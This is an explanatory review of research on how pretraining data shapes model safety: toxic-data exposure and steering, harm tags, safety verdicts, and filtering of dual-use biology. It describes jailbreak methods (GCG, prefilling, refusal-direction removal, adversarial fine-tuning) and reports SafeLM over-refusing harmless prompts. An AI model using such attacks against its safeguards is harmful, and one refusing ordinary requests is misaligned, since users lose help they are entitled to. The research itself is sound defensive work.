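In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on varying amounts of toxic text, which developers usually filter out. They argue that a model trained on some toxic text encodes toxicity more distinctly, which makes toxic output easier to suppress later. They were partly motivated by Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses the toxic vectors in GPT-2 without removing them. They reason that if later training can't delete the concept, the model might as well learn it well during pretraining.

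### More concepts than dimensions

The argument starts from superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that a network encodes, such as being toxic or in French. An activation of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and text has many more properties than that. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can use these extra directions, but doing so causes interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

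Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs that each pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

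The pairs of opposites show why rarity helps. Suppose that one axis encodes toxicity as +1 and French as −1. A later layer can recover both features by treating positive and negative numbers separately. A toxic passage in French scores 0, so both features are lost, but this adds little error overall if such passages are rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that recovery depends on how the features are read. A method that sets negative numbers to zero recovers two features on one axis almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every purely linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Steering away from toxicity along this axis necessarily steers toward French.

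### Entanglement and its lower bound

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's direction:

entanglement of feature i = largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

Each v is a direction of length 1. The absolute value matters because opposite directions also interfere. Toxicity and French in the example above have a cosine similarity of −1 and an entanglement of 1.

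For a less extreme case, suppose the toxicity direction is (1, 0) and the medical vocabulary direction is (0.8, 0.6), so their entanglement is 0.8. A harmless medical passage with the activation (0.8, 0.6) then scores 0.8 for toxicity. Steering away from toxicity by subtracting (1, 0) also lowers the passage's medical score by 0.8. If the entanglement were 0.1, both errors would be 0.1.

When there are more features than dimensions, some entanglement is inevitable. For N features in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives a minimum for the most entangled feature:

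largest entanglement ≥ √[(N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M)]

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(8 ÷ 44), or about 0.43. Li and colleagues also use 0.43 as a minimum for the average feature, which does not follow from the formula alone. A simple arrangement close to the bound uses the directions of (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0), plus the corresponding two directions for every other pair of axes. This gives twelve directions, each with an entanglement of 0.5.

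Features need not share the overlap equally. Here are two ways of placing three features in two dimensions:

| Angles of A, B and C | Entanglement of A | Entanglement of B | Entanglement of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60°, 120° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0°, 30°, 105° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

The second arrangement isolates C but pushes A and B together. Li and colleagues hope that extra data will isolate toxicity in the same way, but in a crowded space this might make some other concepts harder to tell apart.

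Overlap can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. Each word's reconstruction combines its own signal with interference from words whose directions overlap with it. Because "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct both. The networks used such overlap most when they had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. They also placed the months in a circle.

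High entanglement may therefore reflect real associations in the text. If hostile posts often mention particular ethnic groups, an overlap between a model's representations of toxicity and of those groups would help it predict the next word. But steering away from toxicity would then also suppress neutral mentions of the groups. This example is an inference from the work of Prieto and colleagues, who studied reconstruction, not steering.

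### A rare feature in a toy model

Li and colleagues tested whether more data reduces entanglement by training four-layer transformers whose activations had only four numbers. The training text came from three artificial sources, each cycling through the same four symbols in its own order. Each source could produce four distinct sequences, so there were 12 features. They made one source rarer than the other two, varied how much text it contributed, and trained ten networks on each mixture. They used probes to find the features' directions.

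Features from the two common sources had an average entanglement of about 0.8, so the trained networks were far from the best possible arrangement. Features from the rare source were more entangled when that source contributed little data, but their entanglement fell sharply as it contributed more and approached the level of the others.

This supports the idea that scarcity increases entanglement. But the rare features only reached the same level as the others, so it doesn't show that a feature can become much less entangled than the rest. Elhage and colleagues also caution that it is very unclear which findings from such small networks carry over to real ones.

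### Training on 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with the OLMo-1B architecture. The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan posts in steps of five percentage points, from 0 to 25 per cent of the corpus, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They describe the 25 per cent mixture as deliberately exaggerated. They trained two models with different random seeds on each mixture.

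Models trained on more 4chan text answered more accurately when asked whether a statement was toxic. The statements came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated sentences about demographic groups. Longpre and colleagues likewise found in a 2023 study of pretraining data that filtering out toxic text weakened a model's ability to identify toxicity. General ability hardly changed, with an average score of 51 or 52 per cent on eight standard benchmarks for every mixture of 4chan and other text.

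The researchers then trained a separate probe on the activations of each of the 384 attention heads in each model to classify 8,960 ToxiGen statements, holding back a fifth for testing. Average probe accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the 25 per cent model than in the clean one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18. The difference was more noticeable at the top of the range, with more heads reaching high accuracy in the 25 per cent model.

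The average gain is small, at under one point. The test and training statements came from the same dataset, so word cues may have contributed, as they did for harm in Olmo 3. The interval may also be too narrow. It probably treats the 384 heads as separate observations, which would leave out variation between training runs, and each mixture had only two training runs.

Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 25 per cent model. Both lists contain names for groups of people, such as "Gay" in one and "Jews" in the other. Both directions may therefore mix hostility with the groups it usually targets, which would make steering less precise.

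### Steering and what it costs

To reduce toxicity, the researchers used inference-time intervention, a form of steering applied to attention heads. They selected the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted their outputs away from toxicity while the model generated text, at three strengths. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw out toxic continuations. Perspective API, an automated tool, rated the results from 0 to 100. To measure side effects, the researchers recorded the prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

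| Model | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

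Without steering, the 10 per cent model was clearly more toxic than the clean one, but with weak steering it was less toxic. The steering raised the loss by 0.03 in both models and lowered the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the 10 per cent model, compared with 5 in the clean model. This is the best evidence for the claim that exposure to toxic data makes toxicity easier to control.

Results from stronger steering are more mixed, because medium and strong steering raised the loss about twice as much in the 10 per cent model as in the clean one. If toxicity were less entangled with other concepts in the 10 per cent model, steering should do less damage to its general prediction. Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the 10 per cent model and 0.28 in the clean one. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, these increases cut the probability of the correct next token by about 46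 per cent and 24 per cent on average, respectively.

The same steering strength may affect one model more than the other, so it is fairer to compare them at similar losses. On ToxiGen, the 10 per cent model is less toxic with weak steering than the clean model is with strong steering, and its loss is much lower. Its advantage is smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts. There, weak steering of the 10 per cent model gives about the same toxicity as medium steering of the clean model, at a loss of 2.65 instead of 2.72. With medium steering, the 10 per cent model scores 14.28 at a loss of 2.85, nearly tied with the clean model under strong steering, which scores 13.33 at 2.88. Real Toxicity Prompts is the harder test, because the researchers derived their toxicity probes from ToxiGen.

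To limit the increase in loss, Li and colleagues recommend weak steering, which already reduced toxicity more than the other methods they tried on both datasets, with a lower loss than most of them. Those methods included writing toxicity labels into the training text. Prompting for respectful output also worked better on the model trained with 10 per cent 4chan data, where it lowered the ToxiGen score from 49.50 to 29.07, than on the model trained without it, where the score fell from 41.40 to 32.12.

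With more than 10 per cent toxic data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The toy experiment gives no reason to expect this, because entanglement there kept falling as data increased. Perhaps the models' toxicity before steering grew faster than their encoding of toxicity improved, leaving more for steering to remove. Li and colleagues do not settle the cause, and advise developers to find the right amount of toxic data by experiment. Their probe comparison, which is the evidence for a better encoding, used the 25 per cent model rather than the one with the best steering results.

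### Fine-tuning and preference training

Steering depends on a linear direction, so the researchers also tried methods that don't. They gave the models supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, or DPO on general preference data:

| 4chan share | ToxiGen, fine-tuning | ToxiGen, DPO | Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO | Loss, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
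| 10% | 37.62 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

DPO barely helped the clean model, whose ToxiGen score had been 41.40 before any treatment. With 15 per cent 4chan text, the score after DPO was 26.88, and the loss was almost the same. Supervised fine-tuning produced a similar curve, but its largest improvement over the clean model was less than two points. The DPO result suggests that the benefit isn't limited to steering. But Li and colleagues did not examine activations after this training, so a clearer encoding of toxicity is only one possible explanation.

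They also tested jailbreaks, using a search algorithm called GCG to find text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 prompts in the clean model and 82 per cent in the 10 per cent model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 per cent. The 15-prompt gap between the steered models could easily be chance, and the stronger side effects in the 10 per cent model may have spoiled some harmful answers.

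The researchers did not train the treated models any further, so these experiments don't show whether the reduction in toxicity would last. Lee and colleagues showed that suppressed toxicity can return in GPT-2, and more of it may return in a model pretrained on 4chan. Anyone who can switch the steering off also gets a base model that is more toxic than one pretrained without the 4chan data. Li and colleagues respond that few people now use base models without further treatment, so developers should judge pretraining and post-training together. That is reasonable when a company controls access to the model, but less so when anyone can download the weights.

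### Does lower entanglement explain the result?

Li and colleagues conclude that the models trained on 4chan represent toxicity in a less entangled way, but they measured entanglement only in the toy networks. In the larger models they measured probe accuracy, which can rise without any change in overlap. They note that the number of features in a real model is hard to estimate. This makes the lower bound hard to apply, but one could still compare the toxicity direction with a fixed list of other concepts in both models. Maruyama and Pace made that kind of comparison for categories of harm in Olmo 3.

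The link between separability and steering has better support. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* found that simple measures of separability correlated with how well steering worked across several model families, even after accounting for major confounders. In a synthetic test with superposition, the same measures closely tracked how well the estimated direction matched the true one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts and found that steering was stronger for concepts that were easier to read from a model's activations using a linear map to its output vocabulary. Both studies compare concepts in finished models, so they don't show whether improving a concept's representation through the training data makes it easier to steer.

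The extra training text is another possible explanation, since the 10 per cent model received roughly a tenth more tokens than the clean one. Li and colleagues kept the clean text constant so that any harm from adding 4chan could not come from losing clean data. They also compared checkpoints with equal token counts on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy was 31.2 per cent with no toxic data, 32.8 per cent with 20 per cent and 31.4 per cent with 25 per cent. They report no such check for the probes or for steering. Still, the 10 per cent model predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the clean model did, so the extra text had not simply made it better overall.

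A more informative control would add the same quantity of non-toxic forum posts. Without it, the improvement could come from informal language, or from additional text about the groups that ToxiGen covers. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a similar control when removing text. Small models trained without the toxic sentences in their corpus, about 3.4 per cent of the total, showed significantly less social bias. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. This agrees with the finding that toxic text makes an untreated model worse, though the experiment did not test whether the remaining bias was harder to remove afterwards.

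### Other concepts

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the 4chan experiment. The closest evidence on harmful text in general comes from Sam and colleagues. Among their base models, those trained only on safe pages were the least safe under ordinary generation. They connect this with the result of Li and colleagues, but Li and colleagues used raw 4chan posts, which made base models more toxic, while Sam and colleagues used rewritten harmful pages and examples of refusals. Their safer models may have learned from the refusals and explanations rather than from exposure to harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a comparable pattern for text about AI, where adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved alignment more than filtering out discussion of misaligned ones.

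Filtering out medical knowledge gave a different result. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either by dropping whole documents or by replacing individual medical tokens with a placeholder. They then fine-tuned the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. If a model needs exposure to a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it, the filtered models should have done worse at this.

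The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Linear probes separated medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well in all the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as models grew.

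Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the toxicity result. A model that has never trained on medical tokens can refuse medical questions because the tokens are unfamiliar. Toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words, so unfamiliarity does little to help a model recognise it. They tested this explanation by using probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, and the probes performed poorly on the filtered models. The theory of word co-occurrence also suggests that filtering blurs fine distinctions before broad ones. A model could therefore keep a usable direction for "medical" while losing the detail needed to answer some medical questions and refuse others.

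In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities. In their experiments, filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that stayed ignorant of the subject through substantial retraining. They suspect that exposure to bad data helps only with propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which require no precise facts. They formed this hypothesis after comparing studies that used different models, data and tests. Deception is presumably a propensity, since lying requires no specialist knowledge. If the hypothesis is right, a developer who filtered out accounts of lying could produce a model whose own lies are harder to detect and suppress.

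## Rewriting and tagging harmful web pages

The 4chan experiment added unedited toxic posts to the corpus. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept the subject matter of harmful web pages but presented it differently. They scored pages for safety, rewrote the harmful ones, added examples of refusals and moral reasoning, and marked harmful passages with a tag. Sam and colleagues later used the same data in their study of timing.

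### From a harmful page to training text

The pipeline first gives every page a safety score from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages and gave a short reason for each score. Maini and colleagues trained a small classifier on 10,000 of these examples and had a second language model score pages using the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini. They gave each page the higher of the two scores to miss as few harmful pages as possible.

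Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3. It had to preserve the facts, explain the danger, and make each sentence safe to read by itself. It used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced more than 100 billion tokens. One original page shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with little text beyond a caption. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were often connected to racism.

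The researchers rewrote pages with scores of 4 or 5 as short conversations in which a speaker refuses a harmful request, varying the speakers' names and occupations. They also turned the conversations into articles about the ethics of such requests, and they call these articles "moral education".

The tag, the harm marker introduced earlier, is inserted at random positions in harmful text at a rate of about 5 per cent, and never in safe text. The tagged passages seem to keep their original wording, so training with tags also exposes the model to harmful text that the other steps would have replaced. Maini and colleagues also tried rates of 3 and 10 per cent, but 5 per cent worked best.

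### Using the tag to steer generation

A model should give the tag a probability of about 0.05 at every position if it estimates a 100 per cent chance that the page is harmful, and about 0.01 if it estimates a 20 per cent chance. The tag's probability is therefore a running estimate of harm, which Maini and colleagues use in a procedure called Safe Beam Search.

Ordinary beam search extends several drafts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. The safe version first discards the half of the drafts in which the tag is most likely to come next. Suppose there are four drafts and room to keep two:

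| Draft | Probability of the draft | Probability that the tag comes next | Ordinary search | Safe search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.040 | keep | discard |
| B | 0.25 | 0.001 | keep | keep |
| C | 0.20 | 0.030 | discard | discard |
| D | 0.10 | 0.002 | discard | keep |

Safe Beam Search compares drafts only with one another, so it discards half of them even if all are harmless, and continues with the least suspicious ones even if all are harmful.

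### What each change contributed

Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and tested them at several stages. The ordinary base model had an attack success rate of 44 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the model trained on the altered data. After safety training, all the models complied with few harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the ordinary model's rate rose almost fourfold. These are the rates after the mathematics training:

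| Pretraining data | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8 |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8 |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0 |
| The same, plus tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4 |

Training only on safe pages made the model less safe than training on everything. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding rewritten pages brought the rate down to 33.6 per cent, about 5 points lower than with the unaltered corpus and 10 lower than with the safe pages alone.

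The later steps are harder to interpret. The refusals closely resemble the behaviour the test measures, so they may have given the model more practice at refusing without improving its concept of harm. Each mixture builds on the previous one, so the table also doesn't show what moral education would achieve alone. The last step changes both the training data and the way the model generates text.

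The researchers also tested whether tags work as well if a model first sees them during fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 30 per cent for a model that had seen tags only in fine-tuning and about 8 per cent for one pretrained with them. This is evidence that pretraining makes the behaviour more durable, but the two models seem to differ in more than when they first saw tags. The first had ordinary pretraining, whereas the second's rate matches the one reported for the full pipeline, which also includes rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. In the table, those three had reduced the rate from 38.8 to 20.0 per cent before tags were added.

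A model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too many requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. But SafeLM, the model they released, refused 33.2 per cent of harmless prompts in a later test by Minder and colleagues, whose own models refused 13.6 to 17.2 per cent. In another study, SafeLM declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style because this would be culturally inappropriate. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, refusals of harmless prompts fell to 17.3 per cent, though attacks succeeded more often. Much of the excessive refusal therefore came from post-training, or at least depended on it.

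### When the changes should start

In the timing study, Sam and colleagues compared models that first received the altered data after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining with one that never did. Each model trained only on safe pages until it received the altered data, so the model that never received it trained only on filtered data. The study did not include a model trained on an unaltered corpus. The researchers ran one set of experiments with tags and another with only the rewritten pages and refusals.

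The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated text:

| Test | Best start, ordinary generation | Best start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | 20% | 0% |
| Attacks using GCG | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks ranged only from 35.6 to 37.2 per cent, and the model that had the altered data from the start scored highest. It also answered 12.7 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 6.0 per cent for the model trained only on safe pages. The rewritten pages may have restored facts that the filter removed, as Maini and colleagues intended.

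Sam and colleagues measured separability by training linear probes on the final-layer activation at the last token of each of 500 safe and 500 unsafe web pages. Without tags, an earlier start raised the AUROC only slightly. With tags, it raised the AUROC more, and the model that had tags from the start had the highest AUROC. Trends were similar in the first and thirteenth layers, although separability was lower.

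The pattern persisted after instruction tuning, which is some evidence that a difference in encoding can survive post-training. But in the original pipeline, the instruction data for tagged models included some tagged examples. If Sam and colleagues did the same, post-training may have reinforced the difference. They report no probe results after the mathematics training, when the differences in behaviour were clearest.

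### What the probes may have detected

The same safety scoring scheme determined both the probe's labels and which pages received tags. A model pretrained with those tags had therefore been trained on almost exactly the distinction that the probe tested.

The tag could raise the AUROC in the final layer almost automatically. A language model calculates the score for each next token as the inner product of the final activation and a fixed vector for that token. To predict the tag well, the model must produce activations that give the tag a high score on harmful pages and a low score on safe ones. The tag's vector then works as a linear probe for harm. This follows from how language models produce their output, though Sam and colleagues did not test whether their probe found that vector.

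The high AUROC could therefore mean that the model learned to predict the tag, without having a better general concept of harm. Labels from an independent source would make a better test. Prompts matched for wording, such as the pairs about bombs and bread, would be better still, because a model could learn to predict the tag largely from alarming words. If the models without tags saw only rewritten versions, exposure to the original harmful text could also explain part of the gain, as in the 4chan experiment. A model trained on the same harmful pages without tags would help separate the effect of the tags from the effect of exposure.

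A second difficulty is that the most separable model was not the most robust under ordinary generation. This may be because ordinary generation doesn't require the model to use the separation. In Olmo 3 7B, for example, refusals drew on only part of what the model encoded about morality. Safe Beam Search uses the tag's probability directly, which would explain why introducing the altered data early usually helped with that method. But even with Safe Beam Search, models that received the altered data after 20 or 60 per cent of training resisted GCG attacks better than the most separable model.

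Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a model may benefit from learning general language before it encounters the safety data, because very early safety training could produce shallow rules that are easier to remove. But their probes don't distinguish a shallow rule from a robust concept.

### Earlier labels

An earlier paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), tested conditional training, which labels pretraining text. An automated scorer rates each sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it based on the rating. The model learns to predict both kinds of sentence, but users start generation with the "good" token. The model can thus learn about language from undesirable text without producing such text by default.

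In models of 124 million parameters, conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was a strong alternative, but in two of three tasks it reduced general ability the most of all the methods. Korbak and colleagues also compared labelling throughout pretraining with labelling only in a later fine-tuning stage. For leaks of personal information, such as names and email addresses, the scores were:

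| When the model saw labels | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | 0.0013 |
| Second half only | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth only | 0.0023 |

The models that started later also saw less labelled text, so, as in the timing study, either difference could explain the results. Conditional training didn't make the models fully robust. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output, the scores for such output kept rising over all ten rounds.

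In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues added toxicity labels to training samples as text. In one version, samples began with a score, such as "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5". In the other, they began with a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post", though about 65 per cent of samples had no label. The researchers measured the chance that a model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Adding the sentences reduced this chance by 61 per cent, while replacing toxic samples with non-toxic ones reduced it by 17 per cent.

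Most of the reduction disappeared when the prompt did not include the non-toxic label. The models had learned to produce non-toxic text when given that label, and Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that the toxic label would make their output more toxic. In a small model, labels with exact toxicity scores reduced the chance of toxic output by only 7 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the two rounded values.

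They also found that models trained with non-toxic replacements detected offensive language slightly better than ordinary models did, which suggests that models may not need toxic text to recognise toxicity. In a separate comparison, removing whole toxic documents without replacing them made detection 8 per cent worse. Some of the harm that studies attribute to filtering may therefore come from the amount and choice of text that remains.

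### A verdict after every passage

A tag at a random position can appear before the harmful sentence it is meant to mark. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead insert a verdict directly after each passage, a method they call Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divide documents into passages of up to about 100 words, without splitting ordinary sentences, and a small classifier labels each passage safe or unsafe. An unsafe verdict includes the type of harm and is followed by a token that ends the document, so the model learns to stop after producing something unsafe, without a special search procedure.

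The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They added verdicts during pretraining, during post-training, at both stages or at neither. They attacked the finished models with GCG and with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and the model continues it. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, with the two sets of harmful requests for GCG in separate columns:

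| Verdicts in pretraining | Verdicts in post-training | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 21.19 | 35.70 | 64.24 |
| yes | no | 22.37 | 60.15 | 65.45 |
| no | yes | 4.89 | 7.41 | 17.68 |
| yes | yes | 2.89 | 1.56 | 7.47 |

Verdicts used only in pretraining gave no protection, and AdvBench attacks succeeded much more often than with no verdicts at all. Using verdicts only in post-training produced most of the improvement. Adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining successful attacks by 41 to 79 per cent. This supports the earlier inference from Olmo 3 that a concept learned in pretraining may have little effect on refusals until post-training connects it to them.

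The model trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training also identified more unsafe responses, 91.2 per cent compared with 80.4 per cent for post-training alone, although it raised slightly more false alarms. The advantage persisted in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters but was smaller in larger models. Li, Tang and colleagues measured the models' written judgements and did not probe their activations, so the improvement could come from a better representation of harm or from more practice at turning an existing representation into a verdict.

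More frequent verdicts worked better in a smaller experiment with 360-million-parameter models. Prefilling succeeded 21 per cent of the time with passages of up to 100 words and 39 per cent with passages of up to 300, though the rate fell to 33 per cent at 1,000 words.

### When safe facts combine into unsafe answers

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested filtering and rewriting in an invented medical world. Some sentences go from a drug to its effect, such as "drug B leads to heart failure". These count as safe, even when they warn of a dangerous side effect. Others go from an effect to a drug that causes it. These count as harmful only when the effect is dangerous, because they then tell someone how to injure another person.

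The researchers trained small models on versions of this world, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then attacked them. The percentages show how often the models gave the harmful answer:

| Pretraining data | After prefilling | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Harmful sentences removed, verdicts added | 7.6 | 2.2 |

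The filtered model could work out which drug causes heart failure by reversing a fact it learned from a safe sentence. Removing every mention of dangerous effects brought both rates close to zero but also lowered accuracy on legitimate questions from 73 to 54 per cent.

Rewriting did worse than filtering here, the reverse of the result for ordinary web pages. This is probably because the fact itself is dangerous in this world, and a warning still contains the fact. In the web experiments, the danger came more from the model's willingness to help. Rewriting may be useful for teaching a model how to respond to harm but a poor way to keep dangerous knowledge from it.

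### How much survives further training

The protection that verdicts provide depends on who controls later training. In their main fine-tuning tests, Li, Tang and colleagues assumed that a company offering fine-tuning as a service can mix about 30 of its own safety examples into a customer's data and start every reply with the token that opens a verdict. With these measures, the attack success rate was zero after training on mathematics and 7 per cent after training on harmful answers. Without them, the rates were 20.75 and 79.5 per cent. The model had stopped producing verdicts, though it may still have encoded the difference between safe and unsafe text.

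Minder and colleagues found a similar weakness with another kind of annotation. They used the classifier from the Safety Pretraining pipeline to find harmful documents, then inserted short first-person comments about values into these and an equal amount of harmless text. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in the final stage, so the comparison separates timing from quantity better than Sam and colleagues' study does.

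Early comments led to better choices in moral dilemmas than late ones, by about 19 percentage points in the three-billion-parameter models. Late comments were as good or better at preventing jailbreaks. After training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate for one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and adding comments early gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent for every model. The early models kept their lead on the dilemmas, so the timing of the data affected how well their choices lasted more than how well their refusals lasted.

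The models trained with comments also lost the most resistance to jailbreaks when the researchers removed the refusal direction from their activations. Minder and colleagues suggest that a sharper internal representation of harm may give an attacker a clearer target. If so, the separability that helps a developer steer a model away from harm could also help an attacker steer it toward harm. The researchers did not measure separability in these models, so this explanation is untested.

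## Removing dual-use biology from the pretraining data

Rewriting a harmful page leaves any dangerous facts in the corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead deleted pages about dual-use biology, knowledge that could help people develop either medicines or weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, so they tested whether further training could teach a filtered model the missing material.

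### A keyword list and a classifier

The filter has two stages. The first searches each document for key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the target subjects. Any document containing two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples, which estimates whether the document is about a target subject or only shares some of its vocabulary. Because most documents never reach the classifier, the filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train a model.

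For most of the training data, though, O'Brien and colleagues used the keyword list alone and deleted everything it flagged. Only one model had data that passed through both stages, and only in midtraining, its last 50 billion tokens:

| Model | Pretraining documents removed (%) | Midtraining documents removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 0 |
| Weak filter | 8.42 | 4.96 |
| Strong filter | 8.42 | 9.36 |

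Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the filter has 44 per cent precision at 98 per cent recall. It finds nearly all the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are about something else.

Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and, unlike in the 4chan experiment, all of them trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion. To reach that total, the filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in the filtered models on subjects unrelated to biology.

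### Testing for ignorance

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25 per cent, but a model that knows no biology could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer.

They made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they calculated the probability the model gave to each answer, adjusted for length, without showing it the options together, and took the most probable answer as its choice. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version. On the first, which was still multiple-choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but kept some ability.

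The conditions favoured the filter because its keywords came from documents on the same subjects as the questions. A developer who is less sure which facts are dangerous would probably miss more of them.

### Rerouting activations after training

For comparison, the researchers treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that changes activations directly. It trains small additional matrices in several layers to keep activations on harmless text the same and to turn activations on text about the target subject at right angles to the originals. For example, an activation of (3, 1) might become (−1, 3), which has an inner product of 0 with the original. This is meant to erase any linearly encoded information about the subject. The researchers also tried a variant that disturbs the activations during this training to bring out suppressed knowledge, then trains the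 model not to use it.

Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering gave slightly lower scores when the model could not see the options.

### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The difference appeared when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge through adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to undo a safeguard. They trained each model on the 24,453 documents twice, using about 300 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted throughout, and the researchers estimated that they were more than ten times as resistant as post-training safeguards. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

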